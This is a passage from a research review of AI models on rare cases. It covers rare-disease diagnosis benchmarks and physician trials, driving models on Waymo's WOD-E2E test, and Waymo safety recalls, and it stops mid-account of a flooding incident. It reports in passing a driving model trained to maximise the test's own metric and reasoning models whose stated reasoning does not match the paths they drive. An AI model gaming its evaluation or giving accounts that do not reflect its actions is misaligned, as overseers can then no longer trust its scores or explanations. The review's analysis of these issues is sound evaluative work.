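| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 64.5% | 66 | 2.3 |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 32–46% | 301–421 | 3.7 |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 16–20% | 301 | 1.0 |
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 20–24% | 360–694 | 7.2–8.5 |

"Ultra-rare" here means fewer than one person in a million, and "standalone" means the model had no search tool or other help. Across test sets, accuracy fell by about 5.8 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of ultra-rare diseases.

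Rarity is only part of the explanation. RareBench and MAC Medline have almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases, yet models did about twice as well on RareBench. The Chinese figure comes from a single study of 152 cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read written case descriptions in that study, whereas the Phenopacket Store provides only coded symptoms. The combined average includes two results from the Phenopacket Store, one from Reese and colleagues and one from *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025). The two teams have many members in common, and their sets of cases overlap. The researchers could match only 49.1% of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store to prevalence data.

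Models may also have seen some of the test cases in training. Nguyen and colleagues rated this risk as high for 18 of the 19 results. The exception used MAC Medline, whose case reports date from after 2022, and its accuracy was low. That would fit with exposure having raised the other scores, but MAC Medline also has only one case per disease, which may make it harder. Exomiser could benefit from a similar overlap if curators used a patient's published case report to write the disease profile.

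Splitting a single test set by rarity avoids many of these problems. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Score, Two Decisions* with 2,000 cases from the Phenopacket Store, using a broader definition of ultra-rare, fewer than one person in 100,000. Eight open models, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, ranked the right disease first in about 40% of the less rare cases but in no more than 4.6% of the ultra-rare ones. A few diseases with many patients strongly affect these figures, but with every disease weighted equally, accuracy was still two to six times as high on the less rare diseases.

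Language models recall a fact less reliably when fewer documents mention it, and fewer documents presumably mention the rarer diseases. This may explain the gap. But the gap remained when Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appeared about equally often in text, though they had too few matching pairs to rule the explanation out.

Another possibility is that some rare diseases are harder to recognise from a patient's records. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 158 unpublished hospital records covering nine rare blood diseases. The models did badly on four of the diseases. Researchers had published less about those four than about most of the others, but the records of patients who had them also contained fewer of the words that point to the diagnosis. Doctors and models tended to struggle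 with the same patients (correlation of 0.57 to 0.65, depending on the measure).

Groza and colleagues also reversed the task, giving six models the names of all 10,892 diseases in Orphanet and asking for the main symptoms of each. The models' lists resembled the curated profiles about as closely for ultra-rare diseases as for more common ones. But the exact overlap was low for all diseases, typically less than 10% of the two lists combined, which left little room for a difference to appear.

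The same study suggests that models store more information about rare diseases than their diagnoses show. LIRICAL, another matching tool, ranked diseases about as well with the symptom lists from Claude 3.7 as with Orphanet's own profiles. But when asked to diagnose patients from their symptoms, the models rarely put the right disease in their top ten for more than 10% of patients. A model can apparently list a disease's symptoms and still fail to identify the disease from them. This resembles Gemini 3 Pro's failure to recall rare facts that it had stored.

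### Results for newer models

Jiang and colleagues also tested two versions of DeepSeek-V4, an open model from 2026, on the ultra-rare cases.

| System | Right disease first, ultra-rare cases |
|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 4.6% at most |
| Best of five medical models | 7.6% |
| Exomiser, symptoms only | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 22.4% |
| The researchers' own matching tool | 25.6% |

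The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 did better than Exomiser here, but the comparison is rough because Exomiser's symptom-only mode ranks genes and the others rank diseases. The researchers' matching tool, which uses the same general principle as Exomiser, did best, though its lead over DeepSeek-V4 could be due to chance. Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning arises because the model answered different sets of cases with and without it. On the cases it answered both ways, the gain was only 1.9 points.

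A second test from 2026 is more favourable to specialist tools. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRareBench*, generated artificial patients from disease profiles, with at most four symptoms each, and made most of the symptoms one step vaguer than in the profile. Systems then ranked a fixed list of candidate diseases, typically 69. The score is the average of 1 divided by the right disease's rank, so first place earns 1 and second place earns 0.5. The specialist tools LIRICAL and Exomiser scored 0.502 and 0.322, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller version, scored 0.247. Because the patients came from curated profiles, this test favours tools that search such profiles, whereas real patients often have symptoms that no profile lists.

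Results on the original 5,213 cases depend on the scoring. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on case reports and synthetic cases. It put the right disease in its top five for 48.2% of the cases, ahead of Exomiser and every other system they ran. Under the scoring that Reese and colleagues used, however, Exomiser had the right disease in its top three for 46.3% and its top ten for 58.5%, so its top-five figure must lie between them. RaDaR's lead may therefore come partly from the difference in scoring.

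General models do much better with fuller descriptions. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 8,567 cases, many of them from published reports. Given what a doctor would learn at a first visit, GPT-5 ranked the right disease first in 57.1% of cases. With laboratory and imaging results, this rose to 81.0%. These figures don't show whether GPT-5 or Exomiser is better, because some of the reports may have been in GPT-5's training data and Exomiser was tested on different cases.

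Test results may help most when the disease is rare. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) gave four models 28 cases of a common lung disease and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease that inflames cartilage. Accuracy on the lung disease was 82 to 93% throughout. On the rare disease, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 32% to 71% after it received the examination and laboratory results. Because the study covered only one disease of each kind, it can't separate the effect of rarity from other differences between the two, but it shows that a model can correct a wrong first diagnosis when given more information.

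### Diseases missing from the fine-tuning data

Nguyen and colleagues describe MINT, a small Llama model fine-tuned on rare diseases. In tests on outside data, it ranked the right disease first in 47.6% of cases if the disease had been in its training set and in 7.0% if it hadn't. A model that looked up relevant information scored 13.8% on the unseen diseases. Fine-tuning seems to have taught MINT to recognise particular diseases, with little improvement in diagnosis generally. A doctor can't tell in advance whether a patient's disease was in the training set, so MINT's average accuracy would be a poor guide to its accuracy on the next patient.

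RareSeek, a larger fine-tuned model, also did worse on new data. It scored 68.4% on records from the institution that supplied its training data and 39.2% on RareBench. Access to a database that links diseases to symptoms helped here too. With it, RareSeek scored 41.4% on the Phenopacket Store, where standalone and fine-tuned models mostly scored 19 to 24%.

Medical fine-tuning may even remove useful abilities. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 145 real hospital patients, whose notes yielded an average of 128 coded findings each. Llama 3.3 70B ranked a correct disease first in about 20% of cases, compared with about 10% for OpenBioLLM 70B, a biomedical model built on Llama 3. Forgetting during fine-tuning could explain this gap, but the two models also started from different versions of Llama.

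A model trained for a specialist job can carry over what it learns to new diseases if it learns how to compare a patient with a disease's profile. Guo and colleagues trained small ranking models on 1,892 artificial patients, using 21 measures of how well a patient matches a profile, such as how closely the symptoms match. They tested these models on diseases whose groups of related genes had not appeared in training. The best one scored 0.740, compared with 0.247 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.502 for LIRICAL. It probably helped that the training and test patients came from the same artificial process.

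Developers can also use synthetic cases to include more rare diseases in a model's training data. Real case reports in RaDaR's training data covered only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Synthetic cases, which GPT-4o wrote from curated symptom profiles, raised coverage to 32.8%. In a smaller version of the model, adding these cases improved accuracy by about 7 points on diseases that had no real training cases. This approach requires a curated profile for each disease, and nearly 2,000 rare diseases were still missing from the training set.

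### Search tools and hospital records

DeepRare, a system from 2026, combines a general language model with more than 40 specialised tools and sources. Its language model, DeepSeek-V3, ranked the right disease first in 25.6% of cases on its own, while the full system did so in 57.2%, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The full system's accuracy varied from 73% on one public test set to 29% on another drawn from hospital records.

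Chen and colleagues ran DeepRare on patient records from three Chinese hospitals and compared it with RaDaR. They also tested RaDaR with coded symptoms instead of the doctors' full notes. The table gives the share of patients whose disease was among the top five diagnoses.

| Hospital | Patients | RaDaR, full notes | RaDaR, coded symptoms | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 211 | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
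| Xuanwu | 35 | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing | 27 | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

With coded symptoms, RaDaR was slightly ahead of DeepRare at one hospital and behind it at the other two. Its large lead therefore came mainly from reading the full notes. The test was also somewhat unfair to DeepRare, because one of its tools was unavailable and it could search only part of its usual collection of past cases.

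RaDaR lost between a third and three-fifths of its accuracy when symptoms were converted to codes. Some of that loss occurred because software extracted the codes inaccurately, so careful coding by a specialist might reduce it. But comparisons that use only codes, including the one between Exomiser and the 2024 models, leave out information that only the language models could have used. Exomiser may still be more useful to a hospital that already has good codes or genetic data for a patient.

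### Confidence in rare diagnoses

Jiang and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each diagnosis and found them badly overconfident on ultra-rare cases. The models varied widely in how well their confidence separated right diagnoses from wrong ones. Some did little better than chance, while Qwen-32B gave a right diagnosis higher confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time.

Even perfect sorting can't help much if a model has too few right answers to find. Suppose a model sees 1,000 ultra-rare cases and gets 4.6% of them right, which was the best result among the small models. That is 46 right answers. If the hospital accepts only the 100 most confident diagnoses and sends the rest to a specialist, at most 46 of those 100 can be right. In general,

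best possible accuracy on accepted cases = share of all cases the model gets right ÷ share of cases accepted

with a maximum of 100%. A hospital that wanted at least half of the accepted diagnoses to be right couldn't achieve this with these small models by improving their calibration. It would need a more accurate model, or it would have to accept fewer cases. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning, 22.4% divided by 10% is more than 100%, so the limit no longer applies, though its actual accuracy on accepted cases still depends on how well its confidence sorts them.

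Exomiser doesn't state a confidence, but the gap between its two highest scores gives some indication of whether its first suggestion is right. The top score alone was not a reliable guide, probably in part because some patients, such as those with several unusual symptoms, score highly against many diseases at once. Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest removes whatever the two have in common. In the tenth of ultra-rare cases where this gap was largest, Exomiser was right 29.0% of the time, compared with 13.3% overall, though most of its first suggestions were still wrong.

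The gap is less suited to detecting that the right disease isn't on the list, as happens when the disease has no profile. Jiang and colleagues couldn't test this on patients, because the right disease was always among the candidates. Instead, they removed the right answers for some items in two other tasks, finding scientific abstracts and matching medical terms to a database. The gap was never the best of the signals they tried for detecting a missing answer.

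Newer general models may assign confidence more accurately. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test of diagnosis by vision-language models, scored how well each model divided its confidence among four possible diagnoses. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, while several open and medical models had negative scores because they put too much confidence in wrong diagnoses. Accuracy was fairly similar for more common and rarer diseases. This is some evidence that the accuracy of models of this generation doesn't fall steeply on rarer diseases, but the test included few common cases.

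### Physicians with and without a model

Physicians also miss most rare diseases when they work from memory. Chen and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 76 physicians each tried to diagnose five rare cases from their own department. Before they had any help, the physicians diagnosed about 12% of cases correctly.

The *RareLens* study mixed 371 rare cases with 916 others and asked 23 physicians which patients might have a rare disease. Unaided physicians flagged 37% of the rare cases, while RareLens, which combines the outputs of several language models, flagged 78%. With RareLens's help, physicians flagged 57%. The gap in overall accuracy between RareLens and unaided physicians was much smaller, because most of the patients didn't have a rare disease and physicians seldom raised false alarms.

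Models can also suggest a rare disease earlier than doctors do. Chen and colleagues reviewed the records of 113 patients and had RaDaR list up to ten possible diseases after each visit. In 61% of cases, the list included the final diagnosis before the patient's doctors had recorded any suspicion of it. But a list of ten contains at least nine wrong suggestions, and they didn't measure how many unnecessary tests those might have prompted.

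In the second part of the randomised trial, 40 physicians could search the internet and 36 could use both the internet and RaDaR. Physicians with only the internet were right in 28.0% of cases and those who also had RaDaR in 49.4%, with no difference in the time they took. The internet-only group was told not to use any language model, so the trial doesn't show whether RaDaR helps more than an ordinary chat assistant would.

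The physicians also rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 to 27.1% of the wrong diagnoses in the internet group and 65.9% of those in the RaDaR group. Combining these figures with each group's accuracy gives the approximate results for 100 cases.

| Out of 100 cases | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28 | 49 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 20 | 33 |
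| Wrong, lower confidence | 52 | 17 |

With RaDaR, physicians made fewer wrong diagnoses (about 51, down from 72) but were highly confident in more of them (about 33, up from 20). A physician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may skip the extra test or referral that an unsure physician might order. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and because the trial used past cases, the effect on patients is unknown.

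Yu and colleagues looked more closely at what happens when the model is wrong. They had 28 physicians each diagnose five cases of rare blood disease, first alone, then with a list of ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1, and finally with the model's reasoning too. The suggestions improved the accuracy of junior physicians and of those who weren't blood specialists, but didn't significantly change specialists' accuracy. When the list left out the right disease, physicians' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and reading the model's reasoning didn't help them correct their mistakes.

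## Driving models tested on rare road scenes

A self-driving car has to choose its path within seconds, even when the scene is unusual. Researchers usually test how well a model does this by showing it camera recordings of unusual events and scoring the path it proposes for the next few seconds. Many developers now build these models on vision-language models, hoping that knowledge from the web will help with scenes that are rare in driving data.

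### How Waymo found the scenes

WOD-E2E, the dataset that Xu and colleagues drew from Waymo's driving logs, contains 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each. Waymo released 2,037 of them for training and 479 for checking models during development. It uses the other 1,505 as a test and keeps their endings secret. For each test scene, a model receives images from eight cameras, the car's movements over the previous four seconds, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It predicts the car's path for the next five seconds.

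Waymo's software had already labelled the objects, lanes and movements in the logs, so the researchers used rules to find events such as cyclists losing control, uniformed people directing traffic, and animals on the road. For a category called Spotlight, they used Gemini to search for unusual objects and chose difficult scenes by hand. The rules could miss scenes that Waymo's software had mislabelled, so the dataset may contain too few of the objects that existing systems fail to recognise.

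Waymo's web page for the test, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, puts the frequency of these scenes below 0.003%, while Xu and colleagues put it below 0.03%. The mileage they report supports the higher figure.

The training recordings cover the same eleven categories as the test, so fine-tuning on them gives a model many examples of construction detours and swerving cyclists. A good score is therefore better evidence that the model can handle new scenes from these categories than that it can handle other kinds of rare scenes.

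### The Rater Feedback Score

In a rare scene, several responses may be acceptable, including some the recorded driver didn't choose. Xu and colleagues therefore generated up to 64 possible paths for a scene. Trained raters picked three and scored each from 0 to 10. A path started with 10 points and lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.

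The Rater Feedback Score measures how closely a model's path matches one of these three, at 3 seconds and again at 5. If the car is travelling at 11 metres per second (about 25 mph) or faster, the model's path can differ from the rated path by this much without losing points:

| Time | Sideways | Forwards or backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

At lower speeds the allowances shrink, to half these values below 1.4 metres per second. Beyond the allowance, the score falls quickly:

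score = rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the error divided by the allowance, in whichever direction gives the larger result. Suppose a path matches a 10-point reference at 3 seconds but is 2.25 m off sideways at 5 seconds, where the allowance is 1.8 m. Then d is 2.25 ÷ 1.8 = 1.25, and the score at 5 seconds is 10 × 0.1^0.25, or 5.62. The average of 10 and 5.62 is 7.81.

*GGDriver* (2026) notes that no scene scores less than 4, so results lie between 4 and 10. This minimum makes serious errors look milder. A model that turns right when all three rated paths turn left scores 4, and a path that would hit a pedestrian can't score any lower. A model that scored 10 in two-thirds of scenes and 4 in the rest would average 8, the same as one that scored 8 every time. Even perfect driving wouldn't average 10, because the best path in some scenes has a rating as low as 6.

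The score is still a better guide than distance from a single path. Xu and colleagues ran the rated paths in a simulator where other road users reacted to the car, and recorded outcomes such as collisions and leaving the road. The path with the best Rater Feedback Score matched the path with the best outcomes 82% of the time, compared with 51% for average distance.

In this test, a model must submit one path and cannot abstain or report that it is unsure. It loses points if its path is much slower than the best-rated one. As with benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know", a developer who wants a high score has little reason to make the model cautious.

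A model might also score well without understanding the scene. The raters chose moments when the recorded car had already begun to react, for example by braking. Since the model receives the car's recent speed and acceleration, it could continue the braking without recognising the horse that caused it. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes earlier benchmarks where planners got competitive scores from this kind of information, with no input about the traffic. Xu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a model without cameras, so it doesn't show how well a model could score on WOD-E2E from this information alone.

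### Vision-language models and other designs

Xu and colleagues compared six models that outside teams entered. Three use a pretrained vision-language model. Two use diffusion, which starts from random or rough paths and refines them in steps. The last, Swin-Trajectory, is a small network that uses only the three front cameras.

| Model | Design | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.543 |
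| AutoVLA | Vision-language model | 7.556 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion | 7.717 |
| HMVLM | Vision-language model | 7.736 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion | 7.779 |
| Poutine | Vision-language model | 7.986 |

The vision-language models average 7.76 and the others 7.68. That 0.08 difference is about what Waymo's baseline model gained from having more cameras in a separate test. Waymo built this baseline, a simplified model, by fine-tuning Gemini Flash on only the WOD-E2E training recordings. It scored slightly lower than Swin-Trajectory, so starting from a large general model doesn't guarantee a good result.

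All three vision-language models in the table are based on Qwen2.5, yet their scores differ by up to 0.43. HMVLM was trained only on WOD-E2E, without reinforcement learning. AutoVLA and Poutine were each trained on other driving datasets as well, and both used reinforcement learning. AutoVLA's rewarded staying close to the recorded path, while Poutine's rewarded a high Rater Feedback Score, which is also the test's measure. Poutine's lead may therefore come largely from being trained to maximise that score.

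Published scores can also conflict. *HERMES* (2026) lists AutoVLA at 6.94 on the same test, 0.62 below the figure in Xu and colleagues' table. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six models, so comparing scores from different papers can mislead.

An average over all eleven categories might hide an advantage on particular kinds of scene. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FROST-Drive*, give results by category from December 2025, including these:

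| Model | Animals and debris | Special vehicles | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPlan (diffusion) | 8.08 | 7.67 | 6.92 |
| HMVLM (vision-language) | 7.88 | 7.97 | 6.73 |
| Poutine (vision-language) | 8.20 | 8.30 | 6.89 |

Both vision-language models did better than UniPlan around special vehicles, such as an ambulance blocking the road. General knowledge could plausibly help there, because the right response depends on what the vehicle is doing. In scenes with animals and debris, only Poutine did better than UniPlan, and only slightly. Both models did slightly worse than UniPlan on Spotlight, the hand-picked category where broad knowledge might help most. Each category has few test scenes, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

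### The leaderboard in 2026

According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company has no formal contest in 2026 but still accepts leaderboard entries. In October, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) listed the ten best published methods and added a new one that beat them all.

The methods on that list use several kinds of pretraining. *SimWAM* (2026) starts from a model pretrained on video. *RAP* (2025) uses DINOv3, an image model pretrained on a broad range of photographs but no language. *DriveMA* (2026) is a vision-language-action model, a vision-language model trained further to output movements.

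| Method | Pretrained part | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SimWAM | Video model | 7.84 |
| FROST-Drive | Image encoder from a vision-language model | 7.856 |
| Poutine | Vision-language model | 7.986 |
| RAP | Image model | 8.043 |
| DriveMA, 4 billion parameters | Vision-language model | 8.079 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with Seo and Joa's controller | Vision-language-action model | 8.135 |

Every method in this table uses broad pretraining of some kind, so the ranking can't show how a model would do without it. RAP's result is evidence that a planner doesn't need language to do well. But RAP was also trained on hundreds of thousands of simplified drawings of traffic, some showing the scene from another vehicle's position, and then tuned with Waymo's official scorer. Any of these could explain why it beat Poutine.

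The top scores are close, with Alpamayo leading DriveMA by 0.056. If scores vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of an average over 1,505 scenes is 2/√1505, or about 0.05. (The uncertainty in the gap between two models may be smaller, because they face the same scenes.) Model size doesn't seem to matter much in this range, since a version of DriveMA with half as many parameters scored 8.060. On the hand-picked scenes in Spotlight, that version scored 7.25 and RAP scored 7.20, so language gave no clear advantage there.

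Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model, learned to drive with a different car and cameras from Waymo's. Seo and Joa didn't retrain it. They used fixed rules to convert Waymo's images and the paths the model produced from them, and trained only a small controller on 120 Waymo scenes. This is a harder test of generalisation than fine-tuning the model on Waymo's recordings first, but it doesn't separate the effect of broad pretraining from that of Alpamayo's own driving data.

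### Changing only the image encoder

Dong and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They built one planner and changed the image encoder, the part that turns each camera image into numbers for the rest of the model. The four encoders below each have about 300 million parameters.

| Image encoder | Score | Average error over 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then frozen | 7.39 | 3.08 m |
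| Standard encoder, fine-tuned on driving | 7.79 | 2.15 m |
| From a vision-language model, fine-tuned on driving | 8.13 | 2.19 m |
| From the same vision-language model, frozen | 8.17 | 1.88 m |

When both encoders were frozen, meaning their weights stayed fixed while the rest of the planner learned to drive, the one from the vision-language model scored 0.78 higher than the one from ImageNet. The frozen vision-language encoder also scored 0.38 higher than the standard encoder that had adapted to driving. These results are the best evidence from WOD-E2E that broader pretraining helps a planner.

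Fine-tuning the broader encoder on driving data made it slightly worse. The score fell by only 0.04, but the average error grew by 0.31 m. We would expect this if the driving data had overwritten something useful that the encoder learned in pretraining.

The encoders differed in the length of their image descriptions as well as in their pretraining. The frozen encoder in the last row describes each piece of an image with 5,120 numbers. When Dong and colleagues cut a larger vision-language encoder's description from 5,120 numbers to 256, its score fell from 8.17 to 7.68. Longer descriptions might therefore explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it, because an encoder from a smaller vision-language model scored 8.09 with 896 numbers.

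These scores aren't comparable with those on the leaderboard because Dong and colleagues used the development recordings and gave 10 points to the path the car had driven, regardless of how raters would have judged it. Their best version scored 8.24 on this measure and 7.856 on the official test, where Poutine and RAP scored higher.

### Stated reasoning and planned paths

Many of the newer models write out their reasoning before choosing a path. If the path followed from the reasoning, an engineer could read the text to check whether the model had interpreted the scene correctly. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. They used KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 unusual scenes recorded over two years, including accidents, road closures, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h.

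Each path received the score of the reference path it most resembled: 10 points for driving like an expert, 7 for driving at the wrong speed, 4 for ignoring the instruction, 1 for leaving the road, and 0 for crashing. Uncomfortable driving could lower scores in the three highest categories by up to 2 points.

To compare the reasoning with the path, the researchers used a small language model to match each passage of reasoning to the closest action on a fixed list, such as braking or steering left. They then identified the actions in the path. The last column gives the share of scenes in which the path followed every stated action.

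| Model | Type | Path score | All stated actions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Driving model that reasons | 3.13 | 29% |
| UniAD | Driving model without reasoning | 3.29 | – |
| DMAD | Driving model without reasoning | 3.52 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General model | 3.57 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General model | 4.05 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General model | 4.18 | 33% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving model that reasons | 4.69 | 16% |
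| Alpamayo 2 | Driving model that reasons | 5.06 | 14% |

The three general models, which had no special training for driving, planned better paths than UniAD and DMAD, two models built for driving. This result favours broad pretraining, though UniAD dates from 2023 and none of the models had trained on this dataset. Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. AutoVLA is an exception, as it did worse than both UniAD and DMAD. Even Alpamayo 2 averaged well below the 7 points given for a sensible path at the wrong speed.

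The ten reasoning models in the study produced paths that followed every stated action in 3% to 50% of scenes. This standard is strict because each scene involves four actions. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, followed 73% of its individual actions but all four in only 39% of scenes. The matching method worked well on rewordings in English, Spanish and Chinese, so misread text is unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

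When a model's text and path disagreed, the text usually described the better plan. Excluding ties, the actions in the text scored higher in 85% of these cases for Claude and 86% for AutoVLA. Wagner and colleagues then used a simple model of vehicle motion to turn those actions directly into paths, which improved the results of eight of the ten models. These models had apparently generated a reasonable plan but failed to convert it into movement. Language models have the same kind of gap when they store a rare fact but fail to produce it when asked.

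The two Alpamayo models were the exceptions. Their paths were usually better than their stated actions, and following those actions would have lowered their scores by almost 0.4.

The written reasoning had little influence on the paths. Without it, Alpamayo 1.5's score rose from 4.69 to 4.81 and Alpamayo 2's from 5.06 to 5.10, while the score of OneVL, another driving model, fell from 3.91 to 3.85. When the researchers made the Alpamayo models' text so random that it became nonsense, the path scores fell much less than the agreement between text and path did.

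Seo and Joa found a larger effect when they let Alpamayo 1.5 drive in a simulator, where each movement changes what the model sees next. It completed 252 of 300 scenes without causing a collision or leaving the road. It completed 243 with the reasoning removed, and 262 with a controller that adjusted how strongly the reasoning influenced each step of planning. The reasoning seems to have helped overall but led to worse driving in some scenes. In one, the reasoning included a lane change that the road didn't allow, and the car followed it off the recorded path. They ran each scene only once per version, so the nine-scene difference between the normal model and the one without reasoning may be due to chance.

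Wagner and colleagues scored a single planned path instead of letting the model drive in this way, and other road users didn't react. In a separate check, their path scores had a correlation of 0.59 with driving simulator results, so the scores are a useful but imperfect guide.

Sensible text is weak evidence that the car will drive sensibly. A safety engineer could treat a mismatch between text and path as a warning, but this would work poorly for Alpamayo 2, because its text and path disagreed on at least one action in 86% of scenes.

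### How much fine-tuning erases

The small loss that Dong and colleagues saw after fine-tuning raises the question of what a driving model forgets. To measure this, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Fidelity Driving Bench, described in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*. They combined 15 sources of driving images, including WOD-E2E, and used a language model to list the things in each image. They gave each thing a rarity value, using almost the same formula that diagnostic tools use to weight unusual symptoms more heavily. They added up the values for each image, corrected for images that contained many objects, and took roughly the top 2,500. People checked these and kept 1,000 for the test. The rare items included police officers, ships and geese.

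A model looks at each test image and lists the objects a driver should notice. It gets 1 point for an object it describes clearly, 0.5 for a vague description and 0 for a miss. The average, as a percentage, is its recall. The retention rate compares recall before and after fine-tuning:

retention rate = recall after fine-tuning ÷ recall of the base model

RecogDrive-8B was fine-tuned for driving from a base model, the general vision-language model InternVL3-8B. Its recall is 41.3, compared with 55.2 for the base model, which gives a retention rate of about 75% (41.3 ÷ 55.2). Over the same fine-tuning, its score for answering questions about traffic rose from 42.4 to 45.5, so a developer who checked only that score would miss the drop in recall.

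RecogDrive-8B kept more of its base model's recall than any other model in the comparison. ImpromptuVLA-7B kept 67.5%, and its score on traffic questions rose from 31.0 to 46.3. Several models kept less than half. Mao and colleagues conclude that varied training data reduces forgetting, because models fine-tuned on many datasets generally kept more than those fine-tuned on one. But WiseAD, which was fine-tuned on three datasets, kept the least, about 26%, with a recall of 5.2 against its base model's 19.7. The models also differ in size and base model, so variety in the training data can't be the whole explanation.

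### Three ways to fine-tune the same model

Mao and colleagues then fine-tuned one vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in different ways on their own training data. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Their own method, the Drive Expert Adapter, trains several such sets and selects among them based on the scene and the question. It also adds learned prompts, which are strings of numbers placed before the user's question.

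| Version | Object recall | Retention rate | Traffic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.8 | – | 28.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Drive Expert Adapter | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 |

LoRA caused almost as much forgetting as full fine-tuning and made the traffic answers worse. It keeps the original weights, but this offers limited protection because the added weights still affect how the model responds to every image. When the researchers tried LoRA on five other models, all five lost recall and only two got better at traffic questions.

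The adapter did best on both measures, but it still lost about a fifth of the original recall. Its advantage comes partly from the method and partly from the data. ImpromptuVLA-3B, a full fine-tune of the same Qwen model on a different dataset, kept 68.4% of the original recall. The adapter kept 76.0% when trained on that dataset and 79.0% when trained on the researchers' more varied data.

A high retention rate doesn't necessarily make a model the best choice. ImpromptuVLA-7B kept a smaller share of its recall than the 3-billion-parameter model with the adapter, but it started with higher recall and still finished ahead, at 32.2 versus 29.0. For someone choosing between the two, the number of objects each model now detects would matter more than how much recall it lost.

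### Has the model forgotten, or does it just say less?

Fidelity Driving Bench scores what a model writes about a scene, so a model that detects a goose but doesn't mention it gets the same zero as one that never detected it. Fine-tuning on short driving answers could train a model to leave things out. Mao and colleagues attribute the loss from full fine-tuning mainly to the model fitting too closely to the wording of its training questions. If so, the model may still have some of the knowledge, and a differently worded question might recover it.

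The reference answers are another weak point. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, drafted the object lists, and people then corrected them. Another Qwen model judged the tested models' answers. Mao and colleagues repeated the judging with models from Google and OpenAI and got nearly the same ranking, so the choice of judge probably matters little. But all the judges used the same lists, so their agreement doesn't rule out objects that both Qwen and the human checkers missed.

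The benchmark doesn't score a driving path either. Mao and colleagues show scenes where RecogDrive misses kerbs and rocks that InternVL3-8B had recognised, then plans an unsafe path. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, however, fine-tuning the image encoder lowered the driving score by only 0.04. The drop may be small because a planner can steer around a rock without naming it, or because averaging over many scenes hides the few in which forgetting causes a crash. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure object recall and driving on the same scenes, with the same model before and after it forgets.

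## Waymo's robotaxis in situations they had not met

Unlike the models scored in driving benchmarks, Waymo's driverless taxis actually drive the paths they plan. Their mistakes leave a public record because US manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo fills in these reports itself, so they give its own account of each defect. Waymo owns the cars, so a "recall" usually means a software update or a new limit on where they may drive.

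### Where broad pretraining enters the system

Waymo calls the central part of its software a foundation model, meaning one large model that supports many tasks. According to its 2025 description, a fast component combines camera, lidar and radar readings to locate and label objects. A slower component is a Gemini-based vision-language model, which Waymo expects to help in rare scenes. Both feed a third component that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. The slower component is the only one that Waymo says draws on Gemini's general knowledge, so it is unclear how much of the car's behaviour depends on broad pretraining.

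EMMA, a model that Waymo published in 2024, depends much more heavily on pretraining. It is built on Gemini and turns camera images directly into a path. Waymo reported that it could process only a few image frames, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing. Waymo presented EMMA as research, so its results are a poor guide to how the taxis will behave.

### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The water was too deep to cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed.

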